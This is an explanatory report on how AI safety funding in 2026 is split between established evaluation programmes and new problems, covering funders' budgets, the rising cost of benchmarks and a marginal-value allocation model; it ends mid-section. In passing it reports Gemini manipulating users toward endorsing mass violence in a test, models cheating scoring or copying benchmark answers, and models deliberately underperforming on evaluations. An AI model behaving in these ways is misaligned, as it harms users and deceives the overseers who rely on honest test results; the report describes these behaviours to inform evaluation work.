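# How AI safety funding is divided between established programmes and new problems

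## Who pays for AI safety work and what the money buys

AI safety work is the research, testing and institution-building that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund this work, paying for researchers, computing time, training for newcomers and the founding of new organisations. Much of the work needs repeating, since a test result for last year's model is a poor guide to this year's. Funders therefore start each year with existing work to pay for, and only the money left over is available for newly noticed risks.

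### What counts as established and what counts as new

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, wrote one that checks whether a model will try to talk a user into a harmful belief. Founders Pledge, a charity with a small fund for catastrophic risks, describes five grants in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). It reports that in FAR.AI's test, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when someone made it directly.

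Monitoring is repeated observation over time, either of models in use or of the same measurements on successive models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this by tracking the course of AI through benchmarks and public data. Monitoring is difficult because, as Founders Pledge points out, the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark when nobody records the testing conditions. Founders Pledge paid $63,000 towards a public dashboard that puts results in a common format.

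An established programme is safety work that already has money and staff and that people expect to continue. The UK AI Security Institute runs one. It is a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable at a given time) before their release.

A new problem is a risk that does not yet have an established programme, budget line or team. For example, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may develop languages among themselves that people cannot follow. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, released a tool for studying such languages in September 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what, reports that no new funding came with the tool. The most closely related funding was a joint call on the safety of interacting agents, in which five funders offered up to $10 million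 in total. The call closed in August, and the funders had announced no awards by 1 November.

A new problem can quickly become an established programme. Testing for dangerous capabilities, now the clearest example of an established programme, was new in 2023. Late that year Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropies, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists independent, standardised evaluations among its purposes. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which charts research directions by year, places evaluations among the additions of 2021 to 2024. The heights on that chart reflect what its compiler collected, so only the order of appearance is very informative. By June 2026 the US president had signed an order for government testing of frontier models' cyber capabilities before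 release, and the EU AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers in August.

Many risks spend some time between being a new problem and having an established programme. Manipulation is still at this stage. As of mid-2026, Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework tracked it, and the EU AI Office had a legal mandate to police it but lacked the capacity. Founders Pledge paid $200,000 for a six-month task force to fill the gap.

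### The funders and their limits

Ministers and legislatures set the budgets of government institutes. Founders Pledge describes the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the EU AI Office as small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. The institutes also depend on political support, which Founders Pledge thinks has weakened for the British institute. It gave a UK think tank $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the institute and its budget. Governments also make grants. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million to which foundations and AI companies contribute.

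Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest private funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says staff time, rather than money, is currently the main constraint, and describes cutting approval to one sign-off besides the investigator's own. One $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation.

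Other large foundations face different constraints. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI but has publicly named only three people in its AI resilience team. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so its total depends on what they agree to fund. According to its appeal to smaller donors, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025), it had six AI grantmakers going into 2026.

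Small funds depend on each new round of donations. For years, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had a single donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and part-time evaluators recommended where his money should go. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund on the same model, had $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others contributed another $10 million.

AI companies mostly give through pooled funds or in kind, with goods or services instead of cash. Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, offered $5 million, but only to institutions in the United States and Britain. Companies give only as much as they choose to, and they can stop. The AI Safety Fund, which dates from 2023, named its most recent grantees in December 2025, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

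### The main private funders

The table is based on the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition. The last column summarises the bulletin's notes, because some figures are much more reliable than others.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; over $130M in grants awaited final agreement in June |
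| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A ceiling ("up to") that covers all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Plan for the year; over $60M raised by August |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommendations of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round, results unpublished |
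| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate; awards not announced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Running total scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | One year's share of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Running total scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Remaining balance of the old fund |

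The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion. The total still triples without the two funders that have no 2025 figure. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, which is still more than all the other funders combined.

Those sums are somewhat unreliable. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. The rows are also less independent than they look, because Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also funds $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and part of Lightcone's. Forecasts have been far off, and recent ones have been too low. SFF had estimated $14–28 million for its main round but recommended $63 million.

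Announced commitments can far exceed the money paid out. According to a September report by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, relayed by Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements, and disbursed nearly $200 million. Counting the commitments as spending would overstate it about fourfold.

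Coefficient Giving has at least three funding totals for 2025. The public lists for its two relevant funds add up to $409 million. Its own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) is $351 million in commitments, up from $168 million in 2024. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship listing, gives a figure of over $150 million for the technical team alone. These totals can all be correct because each covers a different range of work, but a growth rate calculated from one to another would be meaningless.

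### What kind of work the money buys

For individual recipients, it is fairly clear who pays and what the money buys. FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) sets out a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to add new fellowships and workshops. Other grants are much smaller. BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging about $3,000 each.

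It is much harder to say how funding is split between evaluation and other work across the whole field. The most detailed breakdown a search found is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that is now out of date. It classified 68% of the $28 million in recorded 2024 technical grants as evaluations and benchmarking. The rest went to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness, value alignment, forecasting and fieldbuilding.

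The analyst downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, kept those filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and excluded policy grants. The analyst then assigned each remaining grant a research area, usually from its name alone, and grouped the areas into broader clusters, acknowledging in the post that this produced errors. Excluding evaluations, the grants totalled $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83% over two years.

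The 68% is a share of the $28 million in grants recorded before the year ended, not of all the funder's AI safety spending. It comes to about $19 million, which is 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports as its 2024 commitments across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Evaluations' true share of that wider portfolio could be higher, since the $19 million excludes grants published late or filed elsewhere. Most of the recorded evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so the 68% reflects a burst of new spending rather than continued funding for an established programme.

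The count reflected the analyst's worry that evaluations would show when alarming systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them or prompting any action once they existed. That worry still has force, though the FAR.AI test is a small-scale counterexample. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed its results, Google built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That is one company fixing one behaviour, and it doesn't settle whether a test result would ever stop a release.

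A search found no comparable breakdown of giving in 2025 or 2026. The most likely source for one is Trace, a database that Manifund (2026) opened in August 2026. It covered $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. But AI does most of the tagging by cause, and Manifund warns that the tags may be wrong. The database also includes guesses for funders that publish nothing.

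The remaining data are partial. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts 86% of that fund's $34 million in AI, which separates AI from biosecurity but not testing from other safety research. Three of the five Founders Pledge grants went to evaluation, accounting for $763,000 of roughly $1.16 million, or 66%. By contrast, of the four AI safety grants for which Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post gives an amount, the largest is $160 million for alignment research at a new organisation called Resolution, and only Epoch's $68 million over three years is mainly for measurement. Funders choose such examples to make a point, so a percentage computed from them would be unreliable, but these grants make it doubtful that evaluation still receives two-thirds of the largest funder's technical money.

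### How a funder runs short while the field grows

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work. That month the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 grants since 2017, announced it was closing with about $3.7 million left. It had given $5–6 million a year through 2024, but its giving then dropped to $1.2 million.

One of the fund's managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they had better uses for their time, and that many of the grants they most wanted to make (to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy) carried legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The managers did not give lack of cash as the reason for closing. The successor is short of cash, however, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a seed grant of about $1 million alongside an appeal for donors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans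 for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation cannot rely on its assessment of the old fund when judging the new one.

A funder with hundreds of millions to place sometimes passes some of it down, as with BlueDot, but small grants also take staff time, which the big funder lacks. According to the new fund's announcement, $25,000 is often decisive for a pilot. Giving out $1 billion in grants of that size would mean making 40,000 of them, and Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grant teams. The obvious solution is to make larger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

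Conditions on funding also matter. The computing Nvidia provides cannot be used to pay salaries. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. This keeps it independent but also excludes it from the surge in donations that the rest of the field is waiting for.

That wave is still mostly a forecast. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic's came on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* notes that the company's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Those shares can't fund any work until someone sells them and makes grants. The same newsletter calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety. The table doesn't support that, since the money in its largest row comes from Moskovitz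 and Tuna and the money in the next comes from a stake in OpenAI, though the donors behind the pooled funds are often not public.

It could also shrink before then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it too low. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI, in which case a crash would shrink the old and new funding at the same time.

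## What it costs to keep evaluation and monitoring going

A funder that renews a testing programme at last year's budget will usually get less testing for the money. Testing new models requires longer and harder tasks, each attempt uses more computing, and some of last year's tasks are no longer useful.

### The parts of the bill

The yearly cost of an evaluation programme is roughly:

(models × tasks × runs × cost per run) + replacement tasks + human comparison times + expert review + secure test systems + staff

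Evaluators pay for several runs of each task, where a run is one attempt by one model, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Human comparison times, which record how long skilled people take on the same tasks, give scores a meaning outside the test. A company that gives evaluators free use of its models removes only part of the cost.

The terms in the brackets multiply, so growth in two of them can greatly increase the total cost. In an invented example, a programme tests 12 models on 200 tasks, running each task 5 times per model at $10 a run. The 12,000 runs cost $120,000. A few years later, the programme tests 20 models and each run costs $40. With the same tasks and the same number of runs per task, the bill is $800,000.

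The programme also has to replace 50 tasks that have become too easy with new ones that take a person 16 hours each. Timing three people on every new task, at $100 an hour, adds $240,000. The total is $1.04 million, almost nine times the original bill. That doesn't include writing the new tasks, checking the results or paying permanent staff. It also assumes that everyone finishes. If half the people gave up after 16 hours, getting three complete times per new task would cost $480,000 instead of $240,000.

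METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, has faced most of these costs. It publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Replying to the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind the measure said METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people. It had also spent money on bounties for new tasks and on the systems for the timing. The team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create.

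This saving has left METR relying on estimates for most of its longest tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The forum post's author, who had written one of METR's tasks, distrusted the estimates, partly because the task's writer and the person who tried it out both earned more if they reported more hours. In 2025, leaving out the tasks with estimated times made almost no difference to the trend, perhaps because models nearly always failed them. That result is less reassuring now because, as METR acknowledges, the latest models fail relatively few of its tasks.

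Staff time is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on the price of computing. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the work behind one model's score. Staff first arrange access, try the model on a small practice set and choose the software that gives it tools. They then start six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory the runs take a day, but systems break and tasks need fixing. Afterwards, staff check the runs, partly with software, for cases where the model cheated the scoring, and several people review the suspicious ones.

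The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model, so one team testing 20 models a year in turn would need at least 20 to 40 weeks. METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a score.

Keeping tests secure adds more work. METR can send its private tasks only to a provider that keeps no data, since a leaked task could end up in a later model's training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the reference page for a test made of unsolved mathematics problems, describes a stricter arrangement in which the model works in one sealed container and a second container checks its proof, both without network access. Epoch AI supplies an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers to replace the web.

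### Why runs cost more while models get cheaper

The price of AI has fallen quickly, but whether each evaluation run costs less depends on the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used (the fragments of text that models read and write) by the lowest available price. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

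Both can be true because the best model keeps changing, and each new one tends to be larger and to write out more reasoning before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of computing falls tenfold, but a 1% better score takes a hundred times as much computing. Matching the old record then costs a tenth of what it originally did, while achieving the better score costs ten times that original amount.

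The direction of these trends is more reliable than their size. Few models ever hold a record, so the paper has only seven data points for a science test and five each for a mathematics test and a coding test. On the coding test, it is uncertain even whether the cost of a fixed score fell, because the 90% confidence interval for the annual change runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. Across all the models in the data, including weak ones, the cost of running a test stayed flat or rose.

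Safety programmes pay more over time to test each new frontier model, but less to repeat an old test on small models to find out when a dangerous capability becomes cheap. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) put the cost of thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year. He argues that this is worth paying because capabilities that are expensive to find today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use, and early testing gives everyone else time to prepare.

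Much of the increase comes from the length of the tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't grown. If so, runs cost more mainly because they replace more hours of human work. At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour, a person would cost $1,600 for a 16-hour task. A model run at 3% of that would cost $48, so the $40 run in the example is a fairly modest assumption.

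An evaluator can hold costs down by stopping each run early, but this makes models look weaker than they are. In March 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. It has since tested frontier models with large computing budgets in software engineering, mathematics and healthcare as well.

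Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows the effect of such a limit in dollars. The test has 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, and each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and ran out of budget on the other 66, so the official run cost about $20,000. Four other models solved none. A model tends to spend its whole budget on a problem it fails to solve, so a run costs more when the model solves fewer problems.

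Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and Astra solved five problems in total. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have cut all of them off. Astra solved two of those problems in only one attempt out of three. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced solutions to three more problems and a rough idea of how much luck was involved. This is poor value for a programme that only compares models with one another, but a programme that needs to know whether any model can do something at all may have no cheaper way to find out.

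Repeated runs can make even ordinary tests expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's site, cites a test on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed in all eight runs. It also reports that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. The team has paused testing of new models while it works on reliability.

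The cost of running an evaluation varies widely. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one pass, or $475 a paper. Expensive set-ups don't always score higher. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

Methods for reducing these costs work best on tests that were already cheap. Researchers cut the computing for a large set of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, where each task involves a long sequence of actions, the largest reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Tests in which the agent must train a model allow almost no saving. A threefold saving would reduce the example's $800,000 to about $267,000, still more than double the original bill. Hugging Face argues for sharing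 full records of runs, so that laboratories, academics and auditors don't each pay for the same test. Sharing wouldn't make the first test of a new model cheaper, but it could remove a good deal of duplication afterwards.

### How quickly tests wear out

Recent tests have often lasted months rather than years, so the cost of replacing them adds to the rising cost of runs. METR enlarged its task set, more than doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the set "nearly saturated". In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, as of 6 October the tracker's last logged update was from 8 May.

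Results near the top of a test also depend more on how analysts process them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. The error bars for strong models are already wide. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

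Sometimes the comparison with unaided humans stops working. METR had been running a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, who did some of their work without AI. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore probably underestimated the effect, and METR now considers the method unreliable. Paying for a larger trial of the same kind would repeat the problem.

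FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older set of difficult mathematics problems, shows what maintenance involves. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for improvements, including a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025). Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but an AI-assisted review still flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

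The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors and that 338 problems remain. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier. The corrections had kept that tier useful for less than three months, at least for measuring the strongest model.

Epoch AI is also writing replacements, including a set of open problems with a custom program to check each answer. It says its main cost for these is paying mathematicians. It sells access to the checking programs to help fund more problems. This is a reasonable way to pay for an expensive test, but the only buyer so far is OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the test measures.

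Coding tests have needed even more human checking. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software projects. For the "Verified" version, released in August 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, which suggests that the models had been trained on them.

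OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but had withdrawn the recommendation by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Five engineers had reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

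The three rounds of checking involved more than 7,300 reviews. For illustration, if each review took an hour at $100 an hour, they would have cost over $730,000, for two tests that OpenAI no longer recommends. AI agents can now do part of this work, but they don't yet match the engineers. In the Pro audit, OpenAI's agent-assisted process flagged 200 tasks as broken, while human reviewers flagged 249.

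ARC-AGI-3 stopped being a useful test only because AI systems became more capable. It is a set of game-like environments in which the player must explore to discover the goal. People could solve every one, but in spring 2026 the best AI score was 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the costs of these runs as $26,098 and $18,817 respectively. Both would have exceeded the limit in June for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which was to show only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

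The Erdős set is newer and harder, but it is also losing problems. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the answers, because all of their training data ended by June, but later models may. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves fewer problems. Removing all 17 would change Astra's official score from two out of 68 to zero out of 51, because both problems it solved are among them.

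### What a gap in a series loses

A funder short of money could pause some tests for a year with little harm, but other measurements can't be taken later, because companies withdraw old models and outsiders can then no longer test them. When METR moved to its enlarged set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the testing software, and some had never been close to the frontier. Open-weight models are safer to leave until later, because anyone can download and run them.

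A restarted series may also be hard to compare with the old one. The time horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on METR's old tasks and every 131 days on its new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change of tasks had a larger effect on the estimates for individual models. On the old set, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 26-fold increase. On the new set, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. Combining the old figure for GPT-4 with the new figure for GPT-5 would give a 40-fold increase, which neither set supports.

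The solution is to run some models on both versions. METR did this when it changed its testing software. It ran five models on the old tasks and found that two of them had scored significantly better with the old software. In the invented example, running five models on a second version of the test would take 5,000 runs and cost $200,000. The models must also still be available, so a long pause makes the comparison harder.

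Gaps in measurement do most harm when capabilities are changing quickly. If METR's 131-day doubling time held between 8 May and 6 October, the frontier time horizon more than doubled while the tracker was not being updated. Anyone relying on the tracker had to assume that the trend was continuing, and the main reason to keep measuring is to check that assumption. Skipping a round of tests in a quarter with no important new models would lose almost nothing.

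### When to retire a test

An unbroken series of test results is still a waste if nobody uses it, and an outdated test can mislead people who do. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Someone relying on that test alone could have concluded that progress in coding was slowing. On SWE-bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That figure is also suspect because many of the tasks are broken and some models copied the answers, but the two tests would have given a decision-maker opposite impressions. OpenAI uses such results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so the errors matter for more than rankings.

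Retiring tasks also frees money. In the invented example, dropping 50 of the 200 tasks would save $200,000 a year in runs, enough to cover most of the cost of timing people on 50 new ones. Whether the money would do more good on a new problem depends on the marginal value of each use, which is a separate calculation.

An old test is worth keeping in some form for two reasons. Once the best models can all do something dangerous, the test can be used to find out when cheap models can do it too, and cheap models cost much less to test. An old test can also reveal a decline. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails a problem that an earlier one solved, that is evidence the later model is weaker. It could also be a sign that the model is underperforming on purpose, which METR considers a growing problem for evaluations. A small version of the test is often enough for either use. Researchers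 cut one test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

The following questions help to separate a series worth continuing from a test to retire.

| Question | Reason to continue | Reason to retire |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act on the result? | Someone can name the decision and the score that would change it | Nobody has acted on past results or can say what would make them act |
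| Is there room for scores to move? | Likely changes are larger than the error bars | Models are at the ceiling, or differ only by noise |
| Why do models still fail some tasks? | Reviewers find genuine failures | Reviewers find faulty tasks |
| Have models seen the answers? | The tasks are private, or newer than the training data | Models can recite solutions |
| Could someone measure this later? | The company may withdraw the model | The model's weights are public |
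| Is there a replacement? | None is ready, or no model has taken both tests | A replacement exists and several models have taken both |

The question of which decisions the results would affect should matter most. A test on which even the best models score well below the maximum isn't worth $800,000 a year if no one would do anything differently after seeing the scores. A test that the best models pass easily may still be worth continuing if a pass by a small open-weight model would lead a government to issue a warning. Asking which decision is at stake before the run also makes it harder to justify an old programme afterwards by finding some use for its results.

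There is a clear case for retiring SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks are faulty and models have seen the answers. METR's task set is harder to judge. It can no longer measure the strongest models precisely, but it still works for weaker ones, and METR will need scores on it to connect any longer set of tasks to the results since 2019. METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. This measure would have no past results to compare with, so there is a good case for keeping the old tasks in use until enough models have scores on both measures.

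## How a funder weighs continuing work against a new problem

A funder that retires an old test can spend the money on more testing or on a risk that no team is working on yet. To choose, it has to compare the marginal value of each, meaning the good that the next dollar would do. A programme's record is only a rough guide to this, because its first $5 million may have done a great deal of good while a sixth million would pay for very little that anyone needs.

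### Making the last dollar do equal good

Most work has diminishing returns. Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones.

A funder that can move all its money freely does the most good when the last dollar it spends on new work does as much good as the last dollar it spends on established work. If the last dollar does more good in one of the two, the funder should move money there until the difference disappears. It should put everything into one only if the last dollar there would still do more good than the first dollar spent on the other.

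In an invented example, a funder has $10 million and spends x million on established work and y million on a new problem. The units of good are arbitrary:

- established work produces 6 ln(1 + x)
- new work produces 3 ln(1 + y)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as spending grows. Marginal value is the slope of each curve, which is 6/(1 + x) for established work and 3/(1 + y) for new work. The slopes are equal when x = 1 + 2y. Since x and y add up to 10, established work gets $7 million and new work gets $3 million.

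At that point, extra money would do 0.75 units of good per million in either use. The average is 1.78 units per million for established work and 1.39 for new work. A funder who moved money to established work because of its higher average would reduce the total good.

If the budget falls to $4 million, the same calculation gives $3 million and $1 million, so the new work's share falls. But if new work instead produces 3 ln(1 + 4y), its slope is 12/(1 + 4y), and its share rises when the budget falls.

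| Value of new work (invented) | Budget | Established work | New work | New work's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ln(1 + y) | $10M | $7M | $3M | 30% |
| 3 ln(1 + y) | $4M | $3M | $1M | 25% |
| 3 ln(1 + 4y) | $10M | $6.5M | $3.5M | 35% |
| 3 ln(1 + 4y) | $4M | $2.5M | $1.5M | 37.5% |

The share moves in opposite directions because the two curves give new work different starting rates. The first dollar of new work does good at a rate of 3 units per million with the original curve and 12 with the steeper one, while the rate for established work is 6 with either curve. A small budget covers mostly the earliest spending, so more of it should go to whichever use has the higher starting rate.

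The slope of the steeper curve, 12/(1 + 4y), equals 3/(0.25 + y), so the curve can also be read as describing the same new problem when other people have spent only $250,000 on it, rather than the $1 million implied by the original curve. A budget cut is therefore a reason to favour new work if hardly anyone else is paying for it, and a reason to favour established work if others have already made a start on the new problem, so neither kind of work should be protected as a general rule.

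Funding both continuing and new work matters much more than getting the split exactly right. With $4 million, a funder who kept the percentages from the larger budget would lose less than 0.3% of the possible good with either curve. A funder who dropped new work would lose 7% with the original curve and 28% with the steeper one.

The rule assumes that returns diminish smoothly. If a new team needs $2 million before it can produce anything, a grant of only $1 million would be wasted, so the funder has to choose between funding a full team and funding none. One of the people who answered Chen's questions about a possible AI crash suggested that funding would be worth much less after one. If a crash halved the value of both uses, the best split of a given budget would stay the same. It would change only if the crash reduced one risk more than the other.

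### Estimating marginal value

No funder has curves this precise, so many people in the field estimate marginal value from three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little others are doing about it. Forethought's *Supplement*, an essay on long-term priorities, uses these factors to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the future if humanity survives.

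With suitable units, the factors multiply to give marginal value:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Neglectedness measures the percentage by which extra money increases a field's spending. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million and a 50% increase for one that spends $2 million. If the problems they address were equal in scale and tractability, the money would do 50 times as much good in the smaller field.

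The logarithm in the worked example is a common choice for problems of unknown difficulty. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling of resources adds about the same chance of success, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. That total includes everything people will spend before they need a solution. A problem with no funding today may soon attract plenty, as dangerous-capability testing did in 2023, and an extra dollar is then worth less than it seems.

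A funder that considers grants one at a time can't compare each one with every alternative. It can instead set a funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it will accept. The bar should equal the good done by the last dollar it expects to spend. In the example with the original curve, that is 0.75 units per million dollars with a $10 million budget and 1.5 with a $4 million budget. The same project, if it falls between those two figures, should be funded in the year with the larger budget but not in the year with the smaller one.

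Something similar happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), though the cause was better competition. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) describes serving three times as one of the fund's outside evaluators. Worthy applications were hard to find in 2021, plentiful by 2024 and even more plentiful in 2025, when many came from organisations that were outgrowing what the fund could support.

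A funder compares renewals and new projects fairly only if it holds both to the same standard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes close to this. Past recipients must apply again, and the fund warns them that an earlier grant doesn't guarantee another. Different evaluators take part each time and may disagree with their predecessors. This treats newcomers fairly but makes it hard for an organisation to plan a series of tests that should run for years.

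### How the S-process turns judgements into grants

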